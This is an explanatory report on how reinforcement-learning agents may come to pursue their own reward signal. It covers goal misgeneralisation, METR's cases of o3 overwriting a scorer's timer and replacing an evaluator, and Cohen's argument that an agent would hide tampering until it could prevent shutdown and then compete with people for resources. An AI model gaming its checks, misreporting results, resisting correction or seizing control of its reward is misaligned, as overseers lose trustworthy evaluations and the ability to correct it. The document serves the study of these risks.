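# How an AI agent's learned goal can shift to its own reward signal, and what self-modification adds

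## The intended goal, the reward and the goal an agent learns

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that the kinds of behaviour that earned high rewards become more frequent. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs and robots, and it makes up a large part of the later training of language models. Designers choose the reward to stand for a result they want, such as a clean floor or working code.

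An AI agent can end up pursuing a different goal from the one its designers intended. AI safety researchers have long worried about one form of this. An agent that learns enough about its surroundings may learn about the mechanism that provides its reward. It could then pursue a high reward, or the approval of whatever computes the reward, and treat the task as just the usual way to get it. The problem gets harder if the agent can also change its own goal, code or weights, which is called self-modification. To discuss this, we need to distinguish several things that people usually call "reward" or "goal".

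### Actions, states and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the world is in a state Sₜ and the agent takes an action Aₜ. The world then moves to a new state Sₜ₊₁ with probability T(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ), which depends only on the current state and action. Each state also gives the agent a reward Rₜ. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard agent as one that tries to maximize the expected sum of its rewards.

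A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for every state, it gives the action to take or a probability for each possible action. Training changes this rule. The value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows its policy π: Vπ(s) = E[Rₜ + Rₜ₊₁ + … | Sₜ = s]. Many versions give later rewards slightly less weight. In a maze with a single prize, the square next to the prize carries no reward, but its value is high because the prize is one step away. Many training methods learn the policy and the value function together. One part of the agent, the actor, holds the policy, and another, the critic, estimates the value function. Training shifts the actor towards actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate.

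An agent of this sort can play well without representing what its actions will lead to. Other agents learn a world model, which represents how their actions affect their surroundings and themselves. An agent with a world model can plan by simulating several courses of action, estimating the reward each would bring, and starting on the one with the highest estimate. A chess program's model needs to cover only the board, but if an agent works on the same computer as the software that scores it, a good world model may well cover that software too.

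### Intended, implemented and observed reward

The textbook setting assumes that the designers can assign every state a reward so that collecting reward is the same as doing the task. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption, and a household example shows why.

Suppose a cleaning robot works in a room with a camera on the ceiling. A program counts the dirty patches in the camera's picture and sends the robot a number, which is higher when there are fewer patches. The *intended reward* is the score the designers would give if they could judge every outcome correctly. The *implemented reward function* is whatever actually computes the score. In this example it is the counting program, but in other systems it can be a trained network or a person. The *observed reward* is the number that reaches the robot or its training process.

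All of these normally agree, but they can differ. If the robot sweeps the dirt under a rug, the counting program works as written and gives the robot a high number, while the intended reward stays low. If the robot sticks tape over the lens, the program is still intact, but its images no longer show the floor. The robot might also rewrite the program so that it always returns the top score, or leave the camera and program alone and change the number after the program sends it. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes a hypothetical cleaning agent that finds where its own memory stores the reward and edits the value.

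Everitt and colleagues write the observed reward as R(Sₜ; Θₜ) and the intended reward as R(Sₜ; Θ\*), where Θ stands for the settings that determine which reward function is in force. The intended settings Θ\* stay the same throughout, but the implemented settings Θₜ can change from one step to the next, through the designers' corrections or the agent's own actions. An agent that maximises the sum of its observed rewards can therefore gain either by improving the state of the room or by changing Θₜ.

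One more pair of terms causes a good deal of confusion, since the literature often uses "reward model" for both. In the training of language models, a reward model is a separate network that scores outputs in place of human judges. People rate or compare a sample of outputs, engineers fit a network to those judgements, and the network's score then serves as the reward. It sits outside the agent and is one kind of implemented reward function. A planning agent, though, also needs an estimate of its own of how much reward an imagined situation would bring. That estimate is the reward predictor, and it sits inside the agent. (It differs from the critic in covering the reward of a single situation, where the critic estimates the total still to come.)

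An error in the reward model makes training reinforce the wrong behaviour, whereas an error in the reward predictor gives the agent a false expectation of its reward, which further experience will tend to correct. Even a very accurate reward predictor does not guarantee good behaviour, because it predicts the observed reward. If a robot has tape on the camera, an accurate predictor forecasts a high observed reward.

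### CoinRun and the goal that happened to fit

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward it receives is exactly the intended one. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents handle unfamiliar levels. The agent gets a reward only for reaching the single coin at the far right of the level. Its character starts at the far left, with obstacles and monsters in between.

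Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels of this kind, with the coin always at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. In training, getting the coin and going right had required the same moves.

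Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment with the same amount of training, and their agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A policy that picks at random among moves that all lead right got the coin in 55.50%, because a coin along the route is often hard to miss. Armstrong and colleagues think the remaining 3.63 points may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck, and they show it jumping on the spot against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Their scoring differs from the original, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Their paper mainly presents a remedy that the lead author's company owns, but the result for the ordinary agent does not depend on that remedy.

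The agent could have learned either "go right" or "go to the end wall", since both would explain its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which is consistent with "go right". The critic in the same agent gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those estimates. The actor and critic had therefore learned different stand-ins for the coin. This is a reason for some caution with the phrase "the agent's goal", which here summarises a pattern of behaviour and need not refer to anything stored inside the network.

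This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. An agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though training rewarded the right behaviour. An agent that gets stuck or acts aimlessly in a new setting doesn't fit the definition, because it has lost its competence. That kind of failure is more ordinary and usually less harmful.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of the difference. They compare two explanations of a path τ that the agent took. Either the agent was optimising for some reward function, with probability p_agt(τ), or it was following a fixed rule with no aim, with probability p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralisation occurs when p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average but the reward in the new environment is low. On a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with a goal had produced the paths that led efficiently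 to the wrong square, and 0.0674 for paths that wandered. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as environments grow, so researchers still judge by eye and by follow-up experiments like the one with the wall.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a broader definition that covers any learning system, and add the condition that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting. In one example, which involves no reinforcement learning, they showed Gopher, a language model, ten worked dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown letters and then evaluates an expression. Given "6 + 2", which contains no unknowns, the model output "What's 6?" before the answer. Every example had included a question to the user, and the model had learned to produce at least one question as well as to do the arithmetic.

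In CoinRun, agents went for the coin far more reliably when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. This fix worked because the experimenters already knew which two goals they had to tell apart.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) made some progress, in a toy setting, towards predicting which goal an agent will learn. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve learned a single goal and the rest learned one goal and then a second. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for 276 different pairs. The agents' choices were orderly, even though training had not fixed a preference between most of these objects. Scores given to each object based on three quarters of an agent's choices correctly predicted the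 favoured object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

They also found that goals from the first stage of training survived the second. Agents still favoured the features of their first target even when the second target had none of them. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but an agent that had trained on a red diamond went mainly for red things, and a maze agent from Langosco and colleagues that had trained on a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time. The results come from one network design and one training run per agent, so the particular preferences may not carry over to other systems. The finding that early goals can persist is relevant to language models because developers train them in several stages and tend to think the last stage determines behaviour.

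### When the wrong goal is the reward process itself

In CoinRun, the agent learned to pursue a direction instead of the coin. The rest of this report is about agents that learn to pursue the reward process itself, which could mean the output of the counting program, the number in memory, or the rater's good opinion. For the cleaning robot, the goals "clean the floor" and "make the number high" lead to the same behaviour as long as a clean floor is the only way to get a high number. Once the robot finds the tape, they lead to different behaviour.

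Unusually for a stand-in, the goal "make the number high" matches the observed reward on every level anyone could build. "Go right" matched the reward only because of how the experimenters had laid out the levels, and a few levels with the coin elsewhere broke the match.

None of the agents described above had learned to pursue reward. The CoinRun agent saw only the picture on the screen, and the reward affected it only by changing its network during training. Shah and colleagues describe a more telling case, in which the agent could see its reward. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and during training a second player, an expert, showed it the way. Then the researchers replaced the expert with one that always took a wrong order. The agent observed a negative reward for each wrong sphere, but it kept following and its losses grew. An agent that pursued reward would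 have stopped and tried another order. Evidently an agent can observe its reward throughout training and still learn to pursue something else, in this case following the other player. Whether more capable systems behave differently is partly an empirical question, and experimenters have begun to look for reward-seeking in language models, meaning behaviour that depends on the model's beliefs about what its grader rewards.

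The special case also doesn't fit the formal definition well. Langosco and colleagues recognise goal misgeneralisation by a low reward in the new environment, but a robot that has taped over its camera gets a high observed reward. Anyone who watches only that number will conclude that training went well. The failure is visible only in the intended reward, which nobody can measure directly.

### Gaming, tampering and wireheading

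*Specification gaming* means scoring well through an unintended solution without tampering with the scoring mechanism. The robot that sweeps dirt under the rug is one example. Majha and colleagues describe another, a program in a boat-racing game that went in circles to collect a stray bonus repeatedly and never headed for the finish line.

*Reward tampering* means changing the implemented reward function, or the information it receives, so that the observed reward rises. Everitt and colleagues define these two kinds of tampering separately. Designers hope the implemented function will match the intended one under certain conditions, for instance that the agent does not interfere with the function's source code or the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by making one of those conditions fail. Tampering with the input needs its own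 definition because some changes to the input are harmless, such as when a robot turns its head and changes what its camera shows. An agent tampers with the input when it pushes the relation between the relevant facts (dirt on the floor) and the function's input (patches in the picture) outside the range the designers allowed for.

Gaming and tampering are ways of getting a score. Goal misgeneralisation concerns the goal the agent learns, so it can occur with either of them or with neither. If training rewarded the robot for hiding dirt under the rug, the robot learned what the reward taught, which is gaming without misgeneralisation. A robot that trained under a working camera, learned to pursue the score itself, and reached for the tape at the first opportunity shows both misgeneralisation and tampering. The CoinRun agent misgeneralised but neither gamed nor tampered, since it scored badly.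 It looks like a counterexample to the 2019 conjecture by Majha and colleagues that every conflict between an agent's goals and its designers' is either wireheading or specification gaming.

*Wireheading* is an older term than "reward tampering", and authors disagree on what it covers. It goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains through an electrode, and did so to the point of forgetting to eat. Everitt and colleagues report that the term is used for tampering with the reward program or its output, and they list interference with the human feedback that trains the program separately. An earlier paper on self-modifying agents, by Everitt and other co-authors in 2016, excludes self-modification from the term. Majha and colleagues instead define wireheading as any corruption of the agent's own internal structure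 that brings maximal reward without achieving the designer's goal. Their examples include an agent that edits its stored beliefs and one that replaces the code by which it forms beliefs. Because these definitions differ, a claim that a system "would wirehead" is unclear unless the definition is given, and "reward tampering" is the safer term.

"Reward hacking", which is now the most common phrase in discussions of language models, is looser still. It usually covers gaming and tampering together.

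### The overwritten timer

These distinctions are harder to draw in real cases than in the example of the robot with a roll of tape. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The scoring software compared the kernel's output with a known correct answer and measured how long it took. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a run in which o3 submitted code that searched the scorer's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already worked out, and returned it. The code also switched off the synchronisation between the main program and the graphics processor, so the scorer could no longer measure the real running time and the result looked both correct and almost infinitely fast.

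METR found shortcuts of several sorts on related tasks, and sorting them by the definitions above gives a mixed picture.

| Task | Runs with a shortcut | What o3 did | Term that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel | 6 of 24 | Overwrote the scorer's timer, or copied the scorer's answer | Tampering for the timer; gaming for the copied answer, if the scorer stayed intact |
| Build a system that solves programming problems | 12 of 28 | Replaced the evaluator with one that always gives full marks, or looked for leaked solutions | Tampering for the evaluator; gaming for the search |
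| Speed up a training script | 21 of 21 | Computed the answer in advance and stored it, so that the script seemed fast | Gaming |

The replaced evaluator is the clearest case. It computed the score, so replacing it is tampering with the reward function by any definition. The timer is harder to classify because it could be part of the reward function or a source of its input. In the simplest version, the program overwrites the clock so that it always shows zero seconds. The intended reward depends on the program's actual speed, but the scoring software only converts a number of seconds into a score.

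One can argue that the timing code is part of the reward function. It may sit a few lines from the scoring code in the same file, so a program that changes either one has edited the scorer. One can also argue that a clock is a measuring instrument, like a camera. On this view, the formula that turns seconds into points is unchanged but is applied to a false reading.

Everitt and colleagues accept that the label depends on which part of the environment one chooses to read as the reward function, since the mathematics of states and actions alone does not settle it. But they point out that a reward function takes a definite string of data as its input and can be queried at will, while the relation between the world and that data takes the state of the world as its input and is much harder to query. By that standard, the timer belongs with the inputs. Anyone can enter 3.2 into the scoring formula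 and see the result, but finding out what an accurate clock would show for a given program requires running the program. This seems the better reading, though it would be a mistake to rely on it heavily.

Overwriting the clock is tampering as well as gaming, because the designers assumed the clock would keep tracking real time. The designers of a speed test clearly do assume that, even if they never write it down. A sceptic might still call it only gaming, since the task rewarded a low reading and the program found an unexpected way to produce one. This is hard to refute if the timer is just another object in the environment, because the program has then reached a state that an unchanged formula scores highly. Everitt and colleagues themselves at one point describe input tampering as a kind of gaming in which false information fools the reward function.

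Whether the timer is labelled part of the reward function or an input to it matters in practice, because a remedy for tampering with one can fail to prevent tampering with the other. Suppose the designers build an agent that judges every plan by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by installing a more generous one. If the timing code is part of that function, the agent has no reason to rewrite it. If the timer is an input, the agent still has an incentive to interfere with it, because the current function gives the maximum reward for a false reading of zero seconds.

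We can't tell from the overwritten timer what o3 was pursuing. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, and thinks the model learned the behaviour in training, where cheating had been rewarded, and carried it over to similar tasks. A model might overwrite a timer to get reward, to make the task count as done, or merely out of a habit of taking shortcuts that had worked before.

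## Why reward data cannot show which goal was meant

The CoinRun experimenters separated "get the coin" from "go right" by choosing the training data more carefully. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that no data can separate "clean the floor" from "make the number high" for an agent that has to learn its goal from its rewards. If people send a high reward because the world is in a good state, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that.

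Their argument is about an idealised agent that plans far ahead, learns how the world works as it acts, and reasons well about what it does not know. They conclude from six assumptions that such an agent would take control of its own reward and end up competing with people for resources. Some steps in the argument are much stronger than others.

### The box and the camera

The example avoids the usual difficulty of stating what we want by assuming a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a camera pointed at the box, a program that reads the digits in the picture, and an agent that receives the result as its reward.

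To predict its future rewards, the agent looks for an explanation of its past ones. One explanation is that reward equals the number the box shows. Another is that reward equals the number the camera sees. Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model, because the camera is closer to the agent's own computation, but "box hypothesis" and "camera hypothesis" are easier to keep apart. Either could serve as the agent's reward predictor. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, they fit every past reward equally well. Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change a belief, makes the consequence exact:

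P(camera | data) / P(box | data) = [P(data | camera) / P(data | box)] × [P(camera) / P(box)]

The rewards so far are equally probable under both hypotheses, so the ratio P(data | camera) / P(data | box) equals 1. Even after a million rewards, the agent's relative confidence in the two hypotheses is unchanged.

The agent can break the tie by putting a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The camera then reads the paper, the agent receives that number as its reward, and the box hypothesis has made a false prediction. The result can't go the other way. Someone can change what the camera sees while the box stays the same, but a change to the box affects the reward only by way of the camera. So further data can count against the reading the designers intended and never against the one they feared. (There are hypotheses closer still to the agent, such as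 "reward is the number in a certain memory cell", and similar tests would separate those from the camera hypothesis.)

An accident could provide the same evidence as the piece of paper. If a smudge on the lens once turned a 3 into an 8, the agent has seen the box hypothesis fail without interfering with anything. A looser version, "reward is what the box shows, apart from occasional faults", would still be consistent with the smudge. It matters a great deal whether an agent could also regard its own piece of paper as a fault.

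The designers could hold up the paper themselves and press a button to tell the agent whenever a reward is false. Cohen replies that the camera hypothesis then becomes "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which again fits all the data. He concedes that the box hypothesis needs no such exception. If designers forced enough exceptions on the camera hypothesis, it might become so complicated that the agent would no longer consider it, and he would like to see people investigate this.

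This problem arises even when the objective is well chosen, since the box is assumed to be right. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes a badly specified reward, which calls for a better specification, from interference with the measurement, which calls for agents that cannot control their reward signal.

### The six assumptions

Cohen states and defends the assumptions in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In their original order, and somewhat simplified, they are:

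1. A sufficiently advanced agent thinks up explanations of how its environment works at least as well as a person does. This includes explanations of where its reward comes from.
2. An advanced agent probably understands the costs and benefits of learning something, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It probably has no large initial bias against the camera hypothesis and in favour of the box hypothesis.
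4. Under both hypotheses, a test to tell them apart costs little.
5. If nobody could find a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win.

The assumptions about explanations and initial bias (1 and 3) ensure that the agent takes the camera hypothesis seriously. Rational planning and a test that sacrifices little reward (2 and 4) then lead it to find out which hypothesis is right. The step from test to intervention requires no further assumption about the agent's intelligence, because the wiring determines the test's result and an agent that maximises its long-run reward acts on that result. A lasting intervention does require some way of securing the camera, which is why assumption 5 is needed. Assumptions 5 and 6 together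 imply that the agent comes into conflict with people and can win.

Cohen defends assumption 1 by arguing that some work can't be done well without it. An agent that talks to a depressed patient could hardly outperform a human therapist unless it could guess at the causes of the depression at least as well. He is more careful about assumption 2, because he has designed a theoretical agent that violates it. In the essay, he deliberately uses generous estimates of the chance that each assumption fails. His most generous estimate is for rational planning, with a 40% chance that it fails in at least 40% of the extremely advanced agents that careless developers run. Even so, he puts the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone above 35%. These are his own estimates, and the argument doesn't depend on them.

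### From the test to a conflict with people

After the test, the agent's only aim that matters is to keep a high number in front of the camera for as long as possible. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives a second example, in which an agent gets reward when a camera detects a human smile, so it glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens. Cohen and his co-authors compare the agent to a heroin addict, except that the habit doesn't impair the agent's planning.

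A piece of paper would not keep the reward high for long, though, because people would notice, take it away and probably switch the agent off. The interviewers at Hear This Idea asked why the agent wouldn't just overwrite the number in its own memory, which sounds far easier than taking over the world. Cohen answers that this has the same weakness, because a long-term planner gains little from a maxed-out memory cell if someone shuts the computer down the next day. He therefore expects a competent planner to appear to leave its reward alone until it can stop people from undoing any change it makes.

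Even with a secure camera, the agent can still make its reward slightly more certain. Cohen says in the interview that if the agent can raise the probability of maximal reward over the next million years, evidently meaning from 0.999999 to 0.9999999, it will take the actions that do so. More energy can always provide a little more protection. In an article that The Decoder reprinted, Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the things the agent would guard against, and conclude that it would compete with us for every joule of usable energy on Earth.

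An agent that believed the box hypothesis might seek power too, but in this example it would use that power to make the world better, because the box measures how good the world is. If the reward came from a person who typed in how satisfied they were, an agent that aimed at the person's satisfaction would have to take into account how the person felt about a takeover, while an agent that aimed at the keystrokes would not.

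The last part of the argument is the least secure. It needs an agent that cares about tiny improvements in probability and has nothing else to spend its resources on. It also needs assumption 5, under which our failure to rule something out counts as a reason to think it feasible. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently restrictive physical set-up could make that assumption false. He is more doubtful about using other AI systems as guards, because a much more advanced agent could offer to secure maximal reward for them too, and they would have no reason to refuse. That reply works only if the guards would also take control of their own reward, so it doesn't independently support the conclusion.

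### When a test is worth its cost

Even a slight suspicion that the signal is the goal can make testing worthwhile for the agent. Suppose the ordinary task brings 0.7 reward per step under both hypotheses. Intervening brings 1 per step if the goal is the signal (the camera hypothesis) and 0 if the goal is the state of the world. The agent has 1,000 steps left. It can intervene for one step and return to the task if it gets no reward.

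If the agent never tests, it expects 0.7 × 1,000 = 700. Let p be the probability it gives to the camera hypothesis. If that hypothesis is true, the agent gets 1 during the test and carries on intervening, for a total of 1,000. If the box hypothesis is true, it loses one step and earns 0.7 for the other 999, for a total of 699.3. Testing is better when

1,000p + 699.3(1 − p) > 700,

which holds for p above about 0.0023. An agent that is more than 99.7% sure of the intended reading should still try the other one. The possible loss is 0.7 and the possible gain is 300.

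In the calculation, the zero stands for a step in which the agent neglects its task. If anything, this overstates how much the agent would lose by running the test. A piece of paper in front of the camera doesn't change the box, so an agent that could hold up the paper while it kept working would lose almost nothing.

With N steps left, the threshold is 0.7 / (0.3N + 0.7). Changing one feature of the example at a time gives very different answers.

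| Situation | Testing pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| 1,000 steps left, one-step reversible test | 0.0023 |
| The task already pays 0.99 per step | 0.09 |
| Only 10 steps left | 0.19 |
| The test needs 100 unpaid steps of preparation | 0.26 |
| 20% chance that people notice the test and switch the agent off for good | 0.58 |
| The intervention is irreversible | 0.70 |

An irreversible intervention has the highest threshold because the agent commits all 1,000 steps to the camera hypothesis and learns whether it is true too late to use the answer. The preparation and shutdown cases also have limits beyond which no degree of confidence makes intervening worthwhile. If preparation takes 300 steps without reward, even an agent certain of the camera hypothesis could earn at most 700, the same as by doing the task. A chance of shutdown of just over 30% also removes any expected gain from intervening.

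The argument therefore depends heavily on assumption 4. Cohen claims that a brilliant agent can usually find an experiment that sacrifices little reward, and that anyone who disagrees bears a heavy burden of proof. That seems right for an agent with many kinds of action and little supervision. It is less convincing where people watch for tampering, since the most informative experiments are also the ones that look most like it. A short horizon also makes the assumption harder to satisfy, which is why Cohen counts short-sighted agents among the possible remedies.

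Cohen acknowledges that this assumption rests on an unstated one, that a test is possible. Suppose the agent knows it will never see another reward but still wants to maximise the reward it would have received. No experiment can then separate the hypotheses, so a rational agent would maximise the average of the two predictions, weighted by their probabilities. In the example above, where the agent must choose between the task and the intervention, it would intervene only if p exceeded 0.7. But a very capable agent might manage both, and Cohen imagines it devoting vast resources both to protecting a piece of paper marked "1" and to improving the number on the box.

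### A bias towards the intended goal

The data do not change the odds, so whether the agent runs a test depends on the odds it started with. An agent that gave the camera hypothesis a probability of one in a million would need more than 2.3 million remaining steps for the test in the example to be worthwhile.

Cohen accepts that some agents will have a bias this strong. For a program that has only ever seen chess positions, "reward comes from winning" is a very short explanation. The alternative is longer because it has to include a planet, a computer on it that simulates chess games, and a memory cell that records who won. A rational planner would not use even one move to test the alternative.

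One can roughly estimate the bias required. A common way to favour simple explanations is to halve a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, or binary digit, in its description. In the example with 1,000 steps, nine extra bits are enough to make the test not worth taking. Each doubling of the horizon adds about one bit, so a million steps would require about nineteen. Any description of a camera and a computer would be much longer than that, so the chess program is safe.

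An agent that works in the real world has to describe cameras and computers anyway. Cohen points out that once its world model contains them, "reward is what the camera sees" takes only slightly longer to state than "reward is what the box shows". He expects advanced agents to start from large pre-trained world models, which would already describe cameras and computers. He also expects developers to have less and less reason to confine capable agents to toy worlds like the chessboard, because such agents could pick out useful toy problems for themselves.

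AIXI is an extreme case that has no such bias. It is a theoretical ideal of a reinforcement learner, far too demanding for any computer to run, and it considers every computable explanation of its experience. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, point out that one of these explanations is "I receive reward according to which key is pressed on a certain computer". Since that explanation is true, they expect it to eventually dominate AIXI's beliefs, and AIXI would then take over the keyboard if it had any way to do so.

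Cohen also makes a more general argument against relying on bias. He argues that an agent is dogmatic if it dismisses, without evidence, an explanation that a person would find reasonable, and that dogmatic agents tend to be less competent. This argument is only moderately persuasive, because an agent biased only against hypotheses about its own reward channel need not be dogmatic about anything else. However, nobody has shown how to give a capable agent exactly that bias, and the rewards themselves will not produce it.

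### Explaining reward without pursuing it

The argument so far depends on the agent treating "what explains my reward?" and "what should I pursue?" as the same question. Critics object that the assumption about explanations does not imply that the agent adopts the best explanation of its reward as its goal. A person can work out exactly how a slot machine pays without wanting to play it. Likewise, an agent with a settled goal of its own could investigate where reward comes from and use the knowledge only as a means to that goal.

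In reply, Cohen describes an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use the first few runs of each game to find out what raises the score and the rest to do it. Whatever its deeper reasons, the agent treats the score as information about what it should do, and it can interfere with that information. Cohen thinks this already counts as deliberately optimising reward, and that an agent that found the strategy effective in new games would at least consider it elsewhere.

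The reply shows that strong performance in some settings requires an agent to track its reward, but not whether the agent would cheat if it had a roll of tape. When cheating is impossible, a player who wants a high score only if it comes from playing the game behaves just like one who wants the score by any means. The designers therefore can't tell from success in such games which of these players they have trained. They face the same problem as the agent, because the behaviour they can see fits both goals equally well.

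The honest player knows that tape would raise the displayed score but has no interest in a score of that kind. Cohen would say that it is insufficiently open-minded, like the CoinRun agent that kept running to the right, because an agent that still sees its rewards should notice that its guess has failed and try the other one. But the honest player has not guessed wrong about where points come from. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, makes a related distinction when he argues that reward shapes a trained policy without thereby becoming the policy's goal.

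### Reward as evidence

The philosophy paper *Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) develops this objection more systematically. It starts from a puzzle about what reward corresponds to in people and animals. Reward has to be a simple signal that the brain can learn from, but it is also supposed to be what the creature is ultimately trying to get. Innate signals such as the taste of sugar fit the first role but fit the second poorly, because if they were our ultimate aim, science and love would be only means to pleasant stimulation.

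De Font-Reaulx proposes that the reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the creature tries to maximise. Similarly, we use light on the retina to judge how far away an object is, but our judgement is about the distance, not the retina. Someone who knows that a picture is an optical illusion can discount what it seems to show, and a rational agent should likewise discount a reward it has manufactured.

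In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value u_θ of each step. The agent can't see θ directly, but it receives observations whose probabilities depend on θ, the state of the world and its own action. After each observation, it updates its belief P(θ | history). The standard reinforcement learner is the special case in which the reward signal and the basic value are the same.

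In the example of the box and the camera, an agent that holds up a sheet marked "1" expects to read 1 whatever θ is. The agent learns nothing about θ from the reading, so the test has a downside but no benefit. Intervening would be worthwhile only if the agent already assigned a probability above 0.7 to the idea that the signal itself is what has value. In the earlier calculation, a probability of 0.0023 was enough to make testing worthwhile.

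This does not refute Cohen and colleagues, whose idealised agent also learns about its goal from observations. They include "the goal is the signal" among the possible goals, and no honest reward is ever evidence against it. De Font-Reaulx's agent is safe if it starts with little confidence in that possibility and a correct understanding of how its own actions can falsify the signal, but both must come from something other than the rewards.

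*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that observed rewards alone cannot identify the true reward. Let R(s) be the true reward of a state, between 0 and 1, and let a corruption function C turn it into the observed reward C_s(R(s)). For any such world there is a mirror world in which the true reward is 1 − R(s) and a different corruption function produces the same observed reward in every state. An agent has the same experiences in both worlds, so it cannot tell them apart, even though the best states in one are the worst in the other. The paper's example is a robot that observes a high reward whenever it stands in the shower. The true reward there may be high, or it may be very low and the water may have corrupted the reading. If any form of corruption is possible, no agent can be sure of doing well, so some assumption is needed about how the observed reward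 relates to the true one.

De Font-Reaulx states that the agent's beliefs settle on the true θ if its model is well specified and the evidence is not systematically misleading. They don't settle on it if the basic value is healthy eating and the signal is sweetness. Unlike the textbook picture, the view of reward as evidence describes a coherent agent with no reason to fool itself, but the designers would have to specify when the evidence is good.

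### Ideal planners and trained networks

The argument up to the test is hard to fault for an ideal planner that maximises the reward it will actually receive. If the planner has a long future, is slightly unsure which hypothesis is right, and can run a test that sacrifices little reward, it will run the test, and the result will favour the camera hypothesis. The later claim that the planner would defeat people in a contest for energy depends on many more assumptions about the world and the planner's abilities.

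A trained network need not be a planner of this kind. It may never form explicit hypotheses about its reward, and it may no longer receive any reward after training, in which case an experiment with the camera would give it no new information. The kernel runs in which o3 overwrote the scorer's timer fit Cohen's account poorly, because the model had no reward to gain and tampered openly, long before it could have prevented anyone from correcting the result.

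*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that an AI that understood how reinforcement learning runs on a computer could look back and see that each of its successes ended with a high value in some memory location. It might then tamper with that value at its first opportunity, without ever having tried it in training. The paper compares the AI to a bear cub that does tricks for fish, grows into a grizzly, and realises that it can simply take the fish. The paper classes this as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, but also calls it the uniquely correct way for the AI to generalise.

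Past rewards fit both the memory location and the task, so "correct" is too strong if it means that they favour the memory location. The word is accurate for an agent that already wants reward. The bear wanted fish before anyone trained it, and the analogy assumes that a network comes to want reward as the bear wants fish.

A trained network can tamper with its reward even where an ideal planner would have no reason to. In the experiments of *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), reinforcement learners could tamper with their own reward signal. The reward they could earn by tampering was provably capped, and on every layout the researchers checked, the best policy was to solve the task. The learners still ended up tampering, and returned to the task only when the penalty for tampering was high enough.

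## When the reward mechanism is something the agent can act on

An agent can gain by tampering with its reward only if its actions can affect the reward mechanism and that effect would raise the reward it observes. Both conditions depend on how the designers connected the agent, its surroundings and its scorer, so researchers can often check them before training.

### Reading an incentive from a diagram

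The usual tool for this check is a causal influence diagram, a drawing of a decision problem. Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, diamond-shaped nodes for the rewards it tries to maximise, and round nodes for everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first may causally affect the second. A dotted arrow from a node to a decision means the agent knows that node's value when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

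*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends posts and gets a reward for clicks. The posts it chooses affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. They also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The system may therefore gain by changing what the user thinks. For instance, if emotional users are easier to predict, it may get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

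The general rule is that influencing a variable X can be a means to reward only if X lies on a directed path from a decision D to a reward U:

D → … → X → … → U

If no arrows lead from D to X, the agent cannot change X. If none lead from X to U, changing X does not affect the reward. The first condition rules out the opinions that users held before they saw any posts. The system would benefit from choosing those opinions, but its actions cannot affect them. The second condition rules out side effects. A cleaning robot may wear a track in the carpet every day, but it has no incentive to do so if the track does not affect its reward.

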